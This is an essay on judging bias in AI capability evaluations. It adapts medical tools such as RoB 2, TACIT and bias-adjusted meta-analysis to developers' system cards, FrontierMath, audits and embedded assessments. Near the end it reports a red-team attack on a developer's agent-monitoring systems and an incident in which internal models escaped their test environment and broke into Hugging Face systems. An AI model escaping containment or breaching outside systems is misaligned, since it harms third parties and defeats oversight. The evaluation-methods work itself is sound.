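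To assess selection of the reported result, the reviewer would ask whether OpenAI had also tried the harder format and chosen between the two after seeing the scores. There is no evidence that it did. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the two pairs of scores are not strictly comparable.

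This appraisal is more useful than a rating based on who funded the work because it identifies the fault, its likely direction (understating o3's progress in a dangerous skill) and a remedy (running the harder format). A reviewer would have raised the same objection if a university had produced the 59% figure.

RoB 2 would not have detected the other problem that worried Sterne, the choice of comparator. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.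 Even if every score Google DeepMind reported had been at low risk of bias, readers would still have lacked the comparison with experts, which mattered most.

### What a system card must disclose

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, covers much of what a reviewer would need. They wrote it for fixed-question tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Readers score each of its 28 criteria as one point, half a point or zero.

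A reviewer can use the criteria on elicitation to judge departures from the plan. A developer has to identify the version of the model it tested and say which safeguards were active. For full marks, it must also describe the prompts, tools and scaffolding in detail and state the limits on time and computing. The reviewer can judge missing data only by knowing the number of questions, how the developer chose them if it used only some, and how much refusals affected the test.

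On measurement, a developer should name the grader, describe its instructions and report how well it agreed with human experts. The name matters because researchers have found that grader models can favour answers from their own model family. On selection, the developer should give the number of runs and the margin of error, and either report results under other test conditions or say that it tried none. It should also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it had recorded this in advance.

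STREAM measures only reporting. A badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to notice the flaws. This suits Sterne's approach because it leaves reviewers to judge the methods. But none of the 28 criteria calls for a list of the tests that a developer ran and left out, so a card could meet all of them without answering the ROB-ME questions.

Later guidance adds to the list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Reviewers could use that record to answer most questions about departures and selection. However, the guidance does not cover tests of safeguards or of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Canada's industry department (ISED), in *What information should AI evaluators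 share?*, also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and to give a confidence interval with almost every score. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

### When the answer is "no information"

A weakness of this view is that reviewers can judge only the methods they can see. Reed and colleagues chose three reports that were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For each developer's best-documented test, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 STREAM criteria that applied, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. No report included an example question or a concrete description of the evidence that would have overturned its conclusions. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

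The wider record leaves out much more. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and looked for the few settings needed to rerun each test, such as the maximum length of an answer. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits that testers had set were always missing. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers 0.0%.

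That zero probably overstates the difference. Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards and shared databases, so their records could be missing settings that developers published in system cards. Even so, a reviewer using those records would answer "no information" to nearly every question about how developers ran their tests.

Drug reviewers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. According to *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*, they often have no protocol, so they cannot tell whether a trial departed from its plan. Some answer "no information", which leads to a rating of "some concerns", while others answer "probably no", which leads to "low risk". Such guesses may be one reason reviewers disagree so much. In two studies of the tool, agreement on the overall rating was −0.15 and 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

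With AI tests, reviewers would have to guess under almost every heading. If they rated each gap as "some concerns", most developer-run tests would get the same rating, and the method, like the for-profit rule, would fail to rank them. It could also penalise openness. Suppose two developers each leave the 15% of runs that crashed out of their averages, and only one reports doing so. A reviewer can rate that developer's result at high risk, but can fault the other only for not saying whether it excluded any runs.

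Reviewers could be stricter and treat missing information as high risk. A good argument for this is that a developer must know which prompts it used and how many runs failed, so it could have reported both. The rule would also give developers a reason to disclose more. But until they did, nearly every result would be rated high risk, and reviewers would have done far more work to reach the same conclusion as under the funding rule. One team needed an average of 358 minutes per article to apply RoB 2. At that pace, a system card with 50 results would take one person about 300 hours, so reviewers would have to concentrate on the few results that support the main safety claim.

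Developers sometimes have a legitimate reason to withhold details. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could help an attacker. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in its report. Under STREAM, the criterion then counts as met. The reviewer has to rely on that body's judgment of the method, so it matters what the body saw and whether it was free to criticise.

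AI tests have the advantage of being easier to repeat than drug trials. A trial with thousands of patients is expensive to repeat, but an outsider with access to a model can repeat a benchmark in days, as SecureBio's scores for o3 and o1 illustrate. If a developer doesn't say how it got a score, a reviewer can sometimes find out what the model scores under known conditions.

The tests that matter most to safety are the hardest to rerun. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not let a reviewer reproduce a result, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, private scaffolding or private questions. For instance, most of the expert ratings of Mythos 5.1 were of an early version without the usual safeguards. Customers cannot buy that version, so a reviewer would have to ask Anthropic for it.

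## The view that what matters is the developer's control over the test

If a reviewer has to ask Anthropic for a version of a model that customers cannot buy, Anthropic can refuse or set conditions, such as limiting the time, seeing the report first or keeping the right to block it. Some reviewers think powers like these reveal more about a study than its funding source or the methods described in its report. They want to know who chose the question, ran the study, kept the data, did the analysis and decided what to publish.

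Supporters of this view agree with Bero that a reviewer should look at the people behind a study, because the published paper may not show the choices that mattered. But they also agree with Sterne that money alone doesn't make a result wrong. A company that employs a trial's statistician can change the trial's database, whereas one that only donates pills to a university trial cannot. Some evidence from drug trials supports this view, since estimated effects were larger where the funder had influenced the trial but not where it had only paid.

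Such influence is common. *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis*, the Cochrane review that judged funders by their role, gave high-risk ratings most often because the sponsor had taken part in authorship, data management and analysis, as happened in 39% of the 23 studies.

### Controlled and supported studies

Cochrane uses a similar distinction to decide who may write its reviews. *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) defines an industry-controlled study as one in which a company funds the study, determines at least part of the design, and controls the analysis and reporting. In an industry-supported study, a company provides money or materials, such as drugs or access to a test, but independent researchers keep complete control over the design, methods, analysis and reporting.

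Cochrane bars anyone who helped to run an industry-controlled trial from being the first or last author of a review that might include that trial, but it does not bar people who helped to run an industry-supported one. Neither group may decide whether their own trial belongs in the review, extract its data or rate its risk of bias.

Macbeth and colleagues wrote these definitions for choosing authors, but a reviewer could also use them to sort AI tests. A strict for-profit rule would count free early access to a model against an outside test. The test would count as supported under Cochrane's definitions if the tester controlled everything from design to report.

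Some arrangements fit neither definition. A developer might pay nothing and let an outsider choose, run and analyse the tests, but keep the power to veto the report. The study isn't industry-supported, because the outsider lacks complete control over reporting, and it isn't industry-controlled, because the company neither funded nor designed it. In such cases, a reviewer has to consider each power separately.

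### How TACIT works

Medicine's most developed method for doing this is TACIT, the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials. Lundh and Hróbjartsson designed it because Cochrane's reviewers were both neglecting funding and giving it too much weight. Of 151 Cochrane reviews, only 46 reported who had funded the trials and only 16 reported the trial authors' conflicts of interest. Yet in another sample of 100 reviews, about 30 counted commercial funding in their risk-of-bias ratings.

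Their solution was to separate concern about the people who ran a trial from the risk that its result is biased. A reviewer using TACIT decides only whether a trial raises "notable concern" about conflicts of interest, then looks for bias with other tools. Both Bero and Sterne were in the working group that Hróbjartsson listed when presenting the tool in 2020, which may help explain why the tool does not label a conflict as a bias.

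In the 2020 prototype, the reviewer first lists the funders, sponsors and employees who have conflicts of interest and notes what each of them did in the trial, then does the same for the main academic researchers. For each stage of the trial, the reviewer then asks whether a funder, sponsor or employee with an important conflict had an important role. If one did, the stage raises notable concern. If not, the reviewer asks the same question about the academic researchers. Commercial funders generally count as having an important conflict, but a charity may not. Finally, the reviewer judges the trial as a whole.

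The table gives the prototype's stages, with a column that adapts them to AI.

| Stage | Important roles in a drug trial | What the reviewer checks if there is concern | Similar roles in an AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Writing the protocol | Whether the result applies to the question that matters | Choosing the test, the comparison and the elicitation |
| Conduct | Enrolling patients, giving treatments, managing the database, measuring outcomes, excluding patients | Risk of bias, with RoB 2 | Running the model, keeping the transcripts, grading answers, dropping failed runs |
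| Analysis and reporting | Doing the statistics, writing the paper | Selective reporting and missing results, with RoB 2 and ROB-ME | Calculating the scores, writing the system card, editing or blocking an outsider's report |

Later versions have a simpler structure. In *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Lundh, Boutron and colleagues describe the near-final version they took to a consensus meeting in May 2025. The reviewer answers guidance questions and makes separate judgements about the funders, the main academic researchers and the trial as a whole. The reviewer also judges whether there was enough information to support these conclusions.

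*Notable concerns (and insufficient information disclosed) on COI of trials*, by Meza, Núñez and colleagues, reports a trial run of a prototype in which the reviewer answers guidance questions about whether the funders have conflicts of interest and whether these are important. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no and no. If the trial's paper doesn't give enough information, the reviewer looks elsewhere, for example in the researchers' other publications or on their institutions' websites. The reviewer also grades the information as sufficient, insufficient or very insufficient, which distinguishes a trial whose authors have shown that they had no conflicts from one whose authors disclosed nothing.

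The same team applied the prototype to 17 trials of antipsychotic drugs for autism. Escobar-Liquitay, Franco and colleagues report in *Notable concerns (and insufficient information disclosed) on conflicts of interest of trials* that 14 of the trials raised notable concern. Funders were a reason in ten of them and academic authors in 11, so at least seven had both problems. In four trials, the reviewers found the facts that worried them about the authors only by looking beyond the main publication, so the search was clearly worth making. The information was insufficient or worse in 14 of the 17 trials.

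Reviewers can use the judgements in a sensitivity analysis. The drug maker's trial had an odds ratio of 0.44, and the university's had 1.00. In a hypothetical third trial, which the maker paid for but independent researchers controlled, 45 of 100 patients relapsed on the drug and 55 of 100 on the placebo. The third trial's log odds ratio is −0.401 and its weight is 12.4.

| Trials kept | Pooled odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
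|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.76 |
| Only those without company money | 1.00 | 0.46 to 2.19 |
| Only those without notable concern | 0.77 | 0.49 to 1.21 |

Excluding all company-funded trials leaves one small study. If the reviewer excludes only the trials that the company controlled, they can also keep the company-funded trial run by independent researchers. This narrows the interval considerably, though the drug's benefit is still uncertain. The approach helps only if the researchers were in fact independent, and the reviewer may have to take their word for it.

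TACIT does not seem to have appeared in a journal. In August 2026, Lundh and Hróbjartsson were still offering an unpublished version on a Cochrane website, which said they would submit a manuscript in early 2026. Three of the four studies behind TACIT have been published. In one, experienced trial researchers told interviewers that conflicts of interest can distort a trial in various ways, but that good management may keep their influence small.

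Cochrane has nevertheless adopted the tool's concepts in its handbook. Under its standards, it is "highly desirable", but not mandatory, for reviewers to address conflicts of interest in the trials they include. Cochrane suggests that reviewers consider whether a trial raises notable concern, and then how the conflict might have affected the trial's design, its result and the combined estimate.

### A scale of control for AI tests

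TACIT was written for randomised trials, but its questions about roles suit AI tests well. The table lists the arrangements roughly from the most developer control to the least. The entries are typical, but a contract could change any of them.

| Arrangement | Who chose the test? | Who held the data? | Who could stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run test | The developer | The developer | The developer |
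| Paid contractor whose report the developer can edit | Usually the developer, through the contract | The contractor and the developer | The developer |
| Outside tester with free early access | The tester, within the limits of the access | The tester has its own results, and the developer has any internal records | The tester, and also the developer if the agreement includes a veto |
| Rival developer | The rival | The rival | The rival, and also the developer if they agreed on this |
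| Government institute | The institute | The institute, except for the developer's internal records | The institute or its government, and also the developer if they agreed on this |
| Test of the public model without permission | The tester | The tester | The tester, unless legal threats deter it |

Control over publication needs more attention in AI than the TACIT prototype gives it. The prototype's examples of important roles include writing the paper but not being able to block it. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not do so.

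A developer's veto over publication matters even for the reviews it doesn't block. Suppose a developer invites ten reviews, keeps the right to block any of them, and blocks the three most critical. The seven published reviews could all carry a truthful statement that the developer had changed nothing. Readers could correct for the missing three only if they knew how many reviews the developer had invited.

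The tested company does not control a rival developer, but the rival has its own commercial interest. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and either could have gained from making the other look worse. A reviewer using TACIT would therefore record notable concern about the rival too, though the expected bias would be against the tested company.

Government institutes can set their own agenda. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, prioritizes areas such as chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, and systems that act autonomously. But a government may have reasons to keep a result secret or to stay on good terms with developers, so results may go unpublished even when no developer controls the test.

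A lower position on the scale doesn't necessarily mean better evidence. Someone who tests the public model without permission is independent of the developer but sees only what customers see. For example, a tester with only the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could not have repeated SecureBio's test of a variant that lacked OpenAI's separate filters. The most independent testers therefore often have the least access, so a reviewer should record both what the developer controlled and what the tester could see.

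*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report describe the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. These items would give reviewers much of the information they need to judge the developer's control over the test, and they cover that control more directly than a list of benchmark settings does.

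### Who runs the tests, and who pays for them

Developers have the most control over tests they run themselves, and most of the tests they cite are of this kind. In 2026, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The rest came from a small group of outside evaluators that appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards.

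Some of these outside evaluators had received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Their other funding came largely from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. If two outside groups depend on the same funder, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate funders. Bero makes the same point about many researchers with ties to one company. However, a charity that funds both groups will usually have less to gain from a particular test score than a developer would.

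The counts cover only relationships that evaluators and funders disclosed, and only tests that appear in a system card, so they leave out an outsider's test of the public model unless a developer chose to cite it. They also give a ten-minute benchmark the same weight as a month of expert work. Still, they show that anyone who uses system cards is relying mainly on developers.

Developers can support an evaluator without paying it. METR writes that the companies it has worked with, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, have provided "access and tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Developers measure and charge for model use in tokens, so free tokens are a subsidy. Under Cochrane's definitions, this would make METR's work industry-supported rather than industry-controlled wherever METR fully controlled its tests and reports.

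### FrontierMath

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath illustrates the need to ask about control separately. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, released it in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

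The scale of that support became clear in January 2025, after complaints about the late disclosure. Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and most of the solutions, but Epoch AI was withholding the solutions to 50 so that it could check models independently. The agreement had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director at the time, admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

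There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke it, but OpenAI also ran the December test itself, with its own settings. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the model and got a score of about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better scaffolding, more computing power or a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch AI's test used 290. An OpenAI employee said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, so the two scores may come from different models. OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch AI's.

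If the larger set included all of the smaller one, the change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems has solved 45, so it would score at least 15.5% on the set of 290. In that case, some of the gap must come from the model, its settings or chance. All of these explanations are compatible with honesty, but they show how much the score depended on OpenAI's decisions.

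In November 2024, a reviewer who asked only about funding could not have learned from the paper that OpenAI was paying. A reviewer who looked at the methods would have found difficult, original problems and little to criticise. Under TACIT, the missing information about the funder would have counted as a finding and given the reviewer a reason to ask Epoch AI who owned the problems and who had seen the answers, although Epoch AI had agreed not to say.

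Writing a test and running it are also separate roles, though *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* points out that the boundary between them can be blurred. The paper distinguishes tests developed by governments, by governments with contractors, by outsiders with grants and by AI companies. FrontierMath was written by a respected outside organization, Epoch AI, but an AI company owned the problems and ran the test that produced the widely reported 25% score. A reviewer who recorded only "written by Epoch AI" would have rated the company's control far too low. The score is also out of date, since GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of the benchmark's hardest problems.

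### The proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would also assess how the whole company works, because a model can cause harm before its release and testing the model alone would miss weak security or poor decisions by managers.

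The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much the auditors had to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best that current practice offers and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is level 2, at which auditors would see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

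The levels address who holds the data. A developer could still open all its records to an auditor chosen for being lenient, so Brundage and colleagues propose separate rules for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

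Auditors would define their own measures instead of only checking those the company selected. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a smaller role for outside assessment, as a complement to internal safety work that can help confirm a developer's claims. If outsiders can only confirm claims, the developer still decides what is tested.

Under the proposal, companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors could publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. The auditors' conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, which matters for models that developers update often. A separate body, with standards that the government approves, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

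Some of the proposal's authors work at organisations that already test AI models or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would probably gain work from a rule that required audits. They have an interest in more auditing, just as developers have an interest in less. That isn't a reason to dismiss their argument, but the proposal deserves the same scrutiny as any other document whose authors have a stake in the outcome.

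Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A legal duty removes the developer's choice about whether to have an audit, but if the developer still picks and pays the auditor, it keeps some control over who does the work.

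### Testers who take no money still need access

Critics of this approach can argue that outside testers are less independent than their contracts suggest. A tester who takes no money from a developer may still need early access to its next model. If a harsh report could end that access, the tester has a reason to soften it, even if the developer never makes a threat. A reviewer would not find this pressure in a table of formal powers.

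Developers also decide when outsiders take part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework just 25% on outside replication of its evaluations, because the company promised to work with outsiders only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". Charnock and colleagues quote similar wording from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both use outside evaluators "as appropriate".

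Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote the findings that suit them through the access they grant and the results they feature in their system cards. Leicht thinks developers have used somewhat frightening capability results to their own advantage, which leaves evaluators open to the suspicion that they are helping with publicity. If so, evaluators' dependence on developers could lead to too many impressive demonstrations of danger as well as too much reassurance, so a reviewer cannot correct for it by always assuming that the true risk is higher.

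Supporters of outside testing can reply that testers with privileged access have published unwelcome findings. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues call these embedded assessments, because the evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

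These cases show that dependence on access doesn't always silence a tester. They cannot show how often it does, since nobody sees the reports that testers softened or never wrote. Access was also limited. At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

A stronger reply is to settle the terms before anyone knows the results. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the removals affected the conclusions. Continuous access would also make it harder for a developer to quietly leave a critic out of the next round of testing. The chief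 executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded assessments, and Anthropic's has promised an ongoing arrangement. However, a company can usually withdraw such promises more easily than it can ignore a law.

It is easier to make evaluators independent of a developer's money than of its control over access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. An evaluator would then depend less on any one developer's payments. But if the Forum, which is the companies' industry body, controlled the fund, evaluators could still hesitate to offend the industry as a whole. Each developer would also still decide who could see its unreleased models.

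Outsiders can also test the public version after release and compare their results with what the developer reported, as Epoch AI did with o3. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing by people who follow established practices. Such tests are a useful check on privileged testers as well as developers, because a tester that softened its findings would risk being contradicted. They work less well for claims about internal monitoring or models without safeguards, which outsiders cannot examine.

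For those claims, a reviewer could ask evaluators to list what they requested and what the developer refused. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators a specific reason for each refusal. If evaluators published these lists and the reasons, readers could distinguish a test that found no problem from one in which the developer had not let the evaluator look for one.

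## The view that the bias should be estimated and subtracted

A reviewer who knows exactly what a developer controlled still has to interpret the score it published. If the developer reports that its model solved 80% of the tasks in a test, a reader can't tell from a label such as "high risk of bias" or "notable concern" whether the true figure is closer to 78% or 60%. Some statisticians would estimate how much results of this kind tend to be inflated, subtract that amount, and widen the margin of error because the size of the bias is itself uncertain.

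This approach is compatible with the other views because it requires only a suspected bias and some idea of its size. The suspicion can come from funding, methods or the developer's control over the test. Sterne, who opposes a funding item, helped to develop the approach for trials with flawed methods.

A simpler response is to give a suspect study less weight, as Farrag advised readers to do with vendors' studies. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by the statisticians Spiegelhalter and Best, who gave randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registers 0.5 and series of individual cases 0.2. Such weights change the answer only if better studies disagree with the suspect ones. If a developer ran all ten tests of a model and the reviewer halves the weight of each, the average stays the same.

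### Comparing studies with and without an interested funder

In a funding-stratified analysis, the reviewer pools the studies with an interested funder separately from the rest and compares the two averages. Meta-regression puts the same comparison into one equation:

result = true effect + b × (1 if interested funder, 0 if not) + study variation + error

Here b is the average difference between the two groups of studies. Study variation covers real differences, such as the dose of a drug or the prompts in an AI test, and error covers chance differences. The reviewer can add terms for factors such as dose and the quality of blinding to keep b from including differences unrelated to funding.

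The reviewer also needs a rule for who counts as interested. *Accuracy of rapid point-of-care antigen-based diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2*, a review of rapid Covid tests, used one much like the for-profit rule but also counted declared conflicts of interest. For AI, Reuel and colleagues have already done some of this sorting by labelling each score according to whether the developer, an outsider or both together reported it, and flagging scores that only the developer has reported.

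In the earlier example of two drug trials, b is the difference between the log odds ratios, −0.811, which converts to a ratio of odds ratios of 0.44. As in the subgroup comparison, chance could still explain a difference of that size.

A reviewer can estimate b only if both developer and outside studies exist for the same question. If every study comes from the developer, their average is an estimate of the true effect plus b, and the data can't separate the two. An average score of 80 could mean a true score of 80 and no bias, or a true score of 70 and a bias of 10. Outside tests of a different subject don't help either. If the developer tested hacking and an outsider tested biology, their scores could differ because one subject is harder.

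In education, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same teaching programmes. Studies that a programme's developer had run or paid for found average effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did, after adjusting for other features of the studies and programmes. The researchers couldn't say for certain why, but they found some evidence that developers were more likely to "bury" disappointing results.

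Even when both kinds of study exist, a reviewer who estimates b from those studies in effect excludes the company's results. Subtracting b from the maker's drug trial gives exactly the university's odds ratio of 1.00, because b was the difference between them. With more trials, the estimate of the true effect still comes from the independent studies, and the company's studies help only to show how much results vary. To learn more from the company's results, the reviewer needs information about the bias from another source.

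### How often reviewers have both kinds of study

Medical reviewers often plan comparisons of this kind but then can't make them. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* (Jørgensen, Paludan-Müller and colleagues, 2016) examined 100 Cochrane reviews from late 2014. In 70, the reviewers had planned sensitivity analyses based on risk of bias, but only 19 reviews reported any. Fifty dropped the plan, 41 of them because they had too few trials or too few at low risk. Only 26 of the 100 reviews included both a trial at low risk under every standard heading and a trial at high risk under at least one heading.

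Those analyses sorted trials by risk of bias, not by funding. The figures therefore show how often a reviewer has no sound trials to compare the doubtful ones with, but not how often an analysis stratified by funding would be possible.

At least one meta-analysis in medical AI has separated results by funding source. In *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024) pooled 17 studies of software that looks for broken bones in X-rays, six of them industry-funded. The software found more of the fractures in the funded studies than in the others (94% against 89%), but correctly cleared fewer of the images without a fracture (86% against 90%). Husarek and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain these differences.

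Differences between the products may explain part of the gap. One product, BoneView, had studies both with and without industry funding, but every study of FractureDetect was industry-funded and no study of Rayvolve was. Another product, Enterprise CXR Triage Trauma, detected only 42% of fractures in its single study, which lowered the average for the group without industry funding.

A brief search of two research databases found no similar meta-analysis for general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, which is weak evidence that none exists. Data for such an analysis exist on some topics. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 248 sources that reported on models' social impacts after release. Outsiders produced 211, developers produced 17, and in the other 20 developers reported results for both their own models and rivals'. In system cards, by contrast, about two-thirds of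 the evaluations were internal. If developers' results mostly date from the release and outsiders' from later, a simple comparison could mistake the effect of timing or model version for the effect of who ran the test.

Many products have few or no independent studies to compare with the sponsored ones. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial devices that analyse images of the eye, and only 50 of the studies were independent of the manufacturer. Eight devices had a single study and seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, so regression cannot estimate the bias b for those 15.

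### Subtracting an expected bias

Reviewers can use outside information in a bias-adjusted meta-analysis. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) starts from the point that if the size of a bias were known, a reviewer could shift the result by that amount. Because the size is usually uncertain, the reviewer must also widen the interval.

If the bias has expected value m and standard deviation t, the reviewer subtracts m from the study's result and adds t² to its squared standard error. The reviewer then pools the studies as before, using the new variances to compute the weights.

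Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 80 out of 100 on a test, with a standard error of 2, and an outsider reports 70, with a standard error of 4. Tests of about 400 and 130 questions would produce those standard errors. The reviewer expects that the developer's choices raised its score by 5 points, give or take 6, and assumes for now that the outsider's score is unbiased.

| | Developer's score | Outsider's score | Developer's share of the weight | Combined score | Standard error |
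|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 80 (standard error 2) | 70 (standard error 4) | 80% | 78.0 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted, m = 5 and t = 6 | 75 (standard error 6.3) | 70 (standard error 4) | 29% | 71.4 | 3.4 |
| Adjusted, no outsider | 75 (standard error 6.3) | None | 100% | 75.0 | 6.3 |

The developer's new variance is 2² + 6² = 40, and its square root is 6.3. The adjusted answer is (75/40 + 70/16) / (1/40 + 1/16) = 71.4, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 78, while plain pooling gives about 74 to 82. A reader would be fairly confident after plain pooling that the model could reach 75, but would lean towards doubting it after the adjustment.

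The outsider's score also helps to estimate the bias. Before seeing it, the reviewer expected a bias of 5 points, but the two scores differ by 10. Combining the initial guess with that gap raises the expected bias to about 8. Without the outsider's score, the reviewer would correct the developer's 80 to 75 based only on the initial guess.

More tests from the same developer would not solve this. Suppose the developer runs ten tests, each with a standard error of 2, and the same bias affects them all. Chance errors partly cancel, so their contribution to the variance of the average falls from 4 to 0.4. The variance from the shared bias stays at 36, so the standard error of the average is √36.4, or about 6.0. A reviewer who wrongly treated the ten biases as unrelated would get a standard error of 2.0, which is far too small.

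Even a small outside test would be worth more than additional developer-run tests. An outside test of only 21 questions would have a standard error of about 10 points. Combining it with a single developer-run test would lower the standard error to 5.3 points, which is lower than ten developer-run tests could achieve alone.

All this assumes that the outsider's score is unbiased. But outsiders may draw out less of what a model can do because they have less time or worse tools. If the reviewer thinks the outsider's score is probably 5 points too low, again give or take 6, both corrected scores are 75, and so is the combined score, with a standard error of 4.8. The reviewer therefore has to examine the outsider's elicitation as closely as the developer's.

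### Where the size of the bias comes from

Turner and colleagues get m and t from expert judgement, in small steps. The reviewers first define the question they want to answer, then write a short protocol for an ideal version of each study, with the same aims but no flaws. Differences between the real study and the ideal one are internal biases, such as patients dropping out. Differences between the ideal study and the reviewers' question are external biases, such as a higher dose than doctors would use.

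The distinction is useful for AI tests because a developer might run a multiple-choice biology test with no internal bias and still learn little about whether the model could help someone in a laboratory.

For each bias, several assessors then estimate what effect the study would have appeared to find, chance aside, if the treatment did nothing. They mark a range that they think is twice as likely to contain that effect as to miss it. The middle of the range gives m and half its width gives t. An assessor who thought a developer's score was probably between 1 point too low and 11 points too high would get the 5 and 6 in the example. Ideally the assessors don't know the study's result, since they might otherwise assign a larger bias to a result that surprises them.

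Turner and colleagues tried this on eight studies of anti-D, an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial, and many compared treated women with women from earlier years. The UK's official appraisal had based its main conclusion on just two studies.

The eight studies gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46) before adjustment and 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) after it. The estimate became slightly more favourable because some of the biases had hidden part of the benefit, but its variance almost tripled. The evidence for the injection was still strong, though much weaker than it had appeared before adjustment. The largest study lost the most influence because it had little chance error, so the added uncertainty about bias made a bigger difference to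 its total uncertainty.

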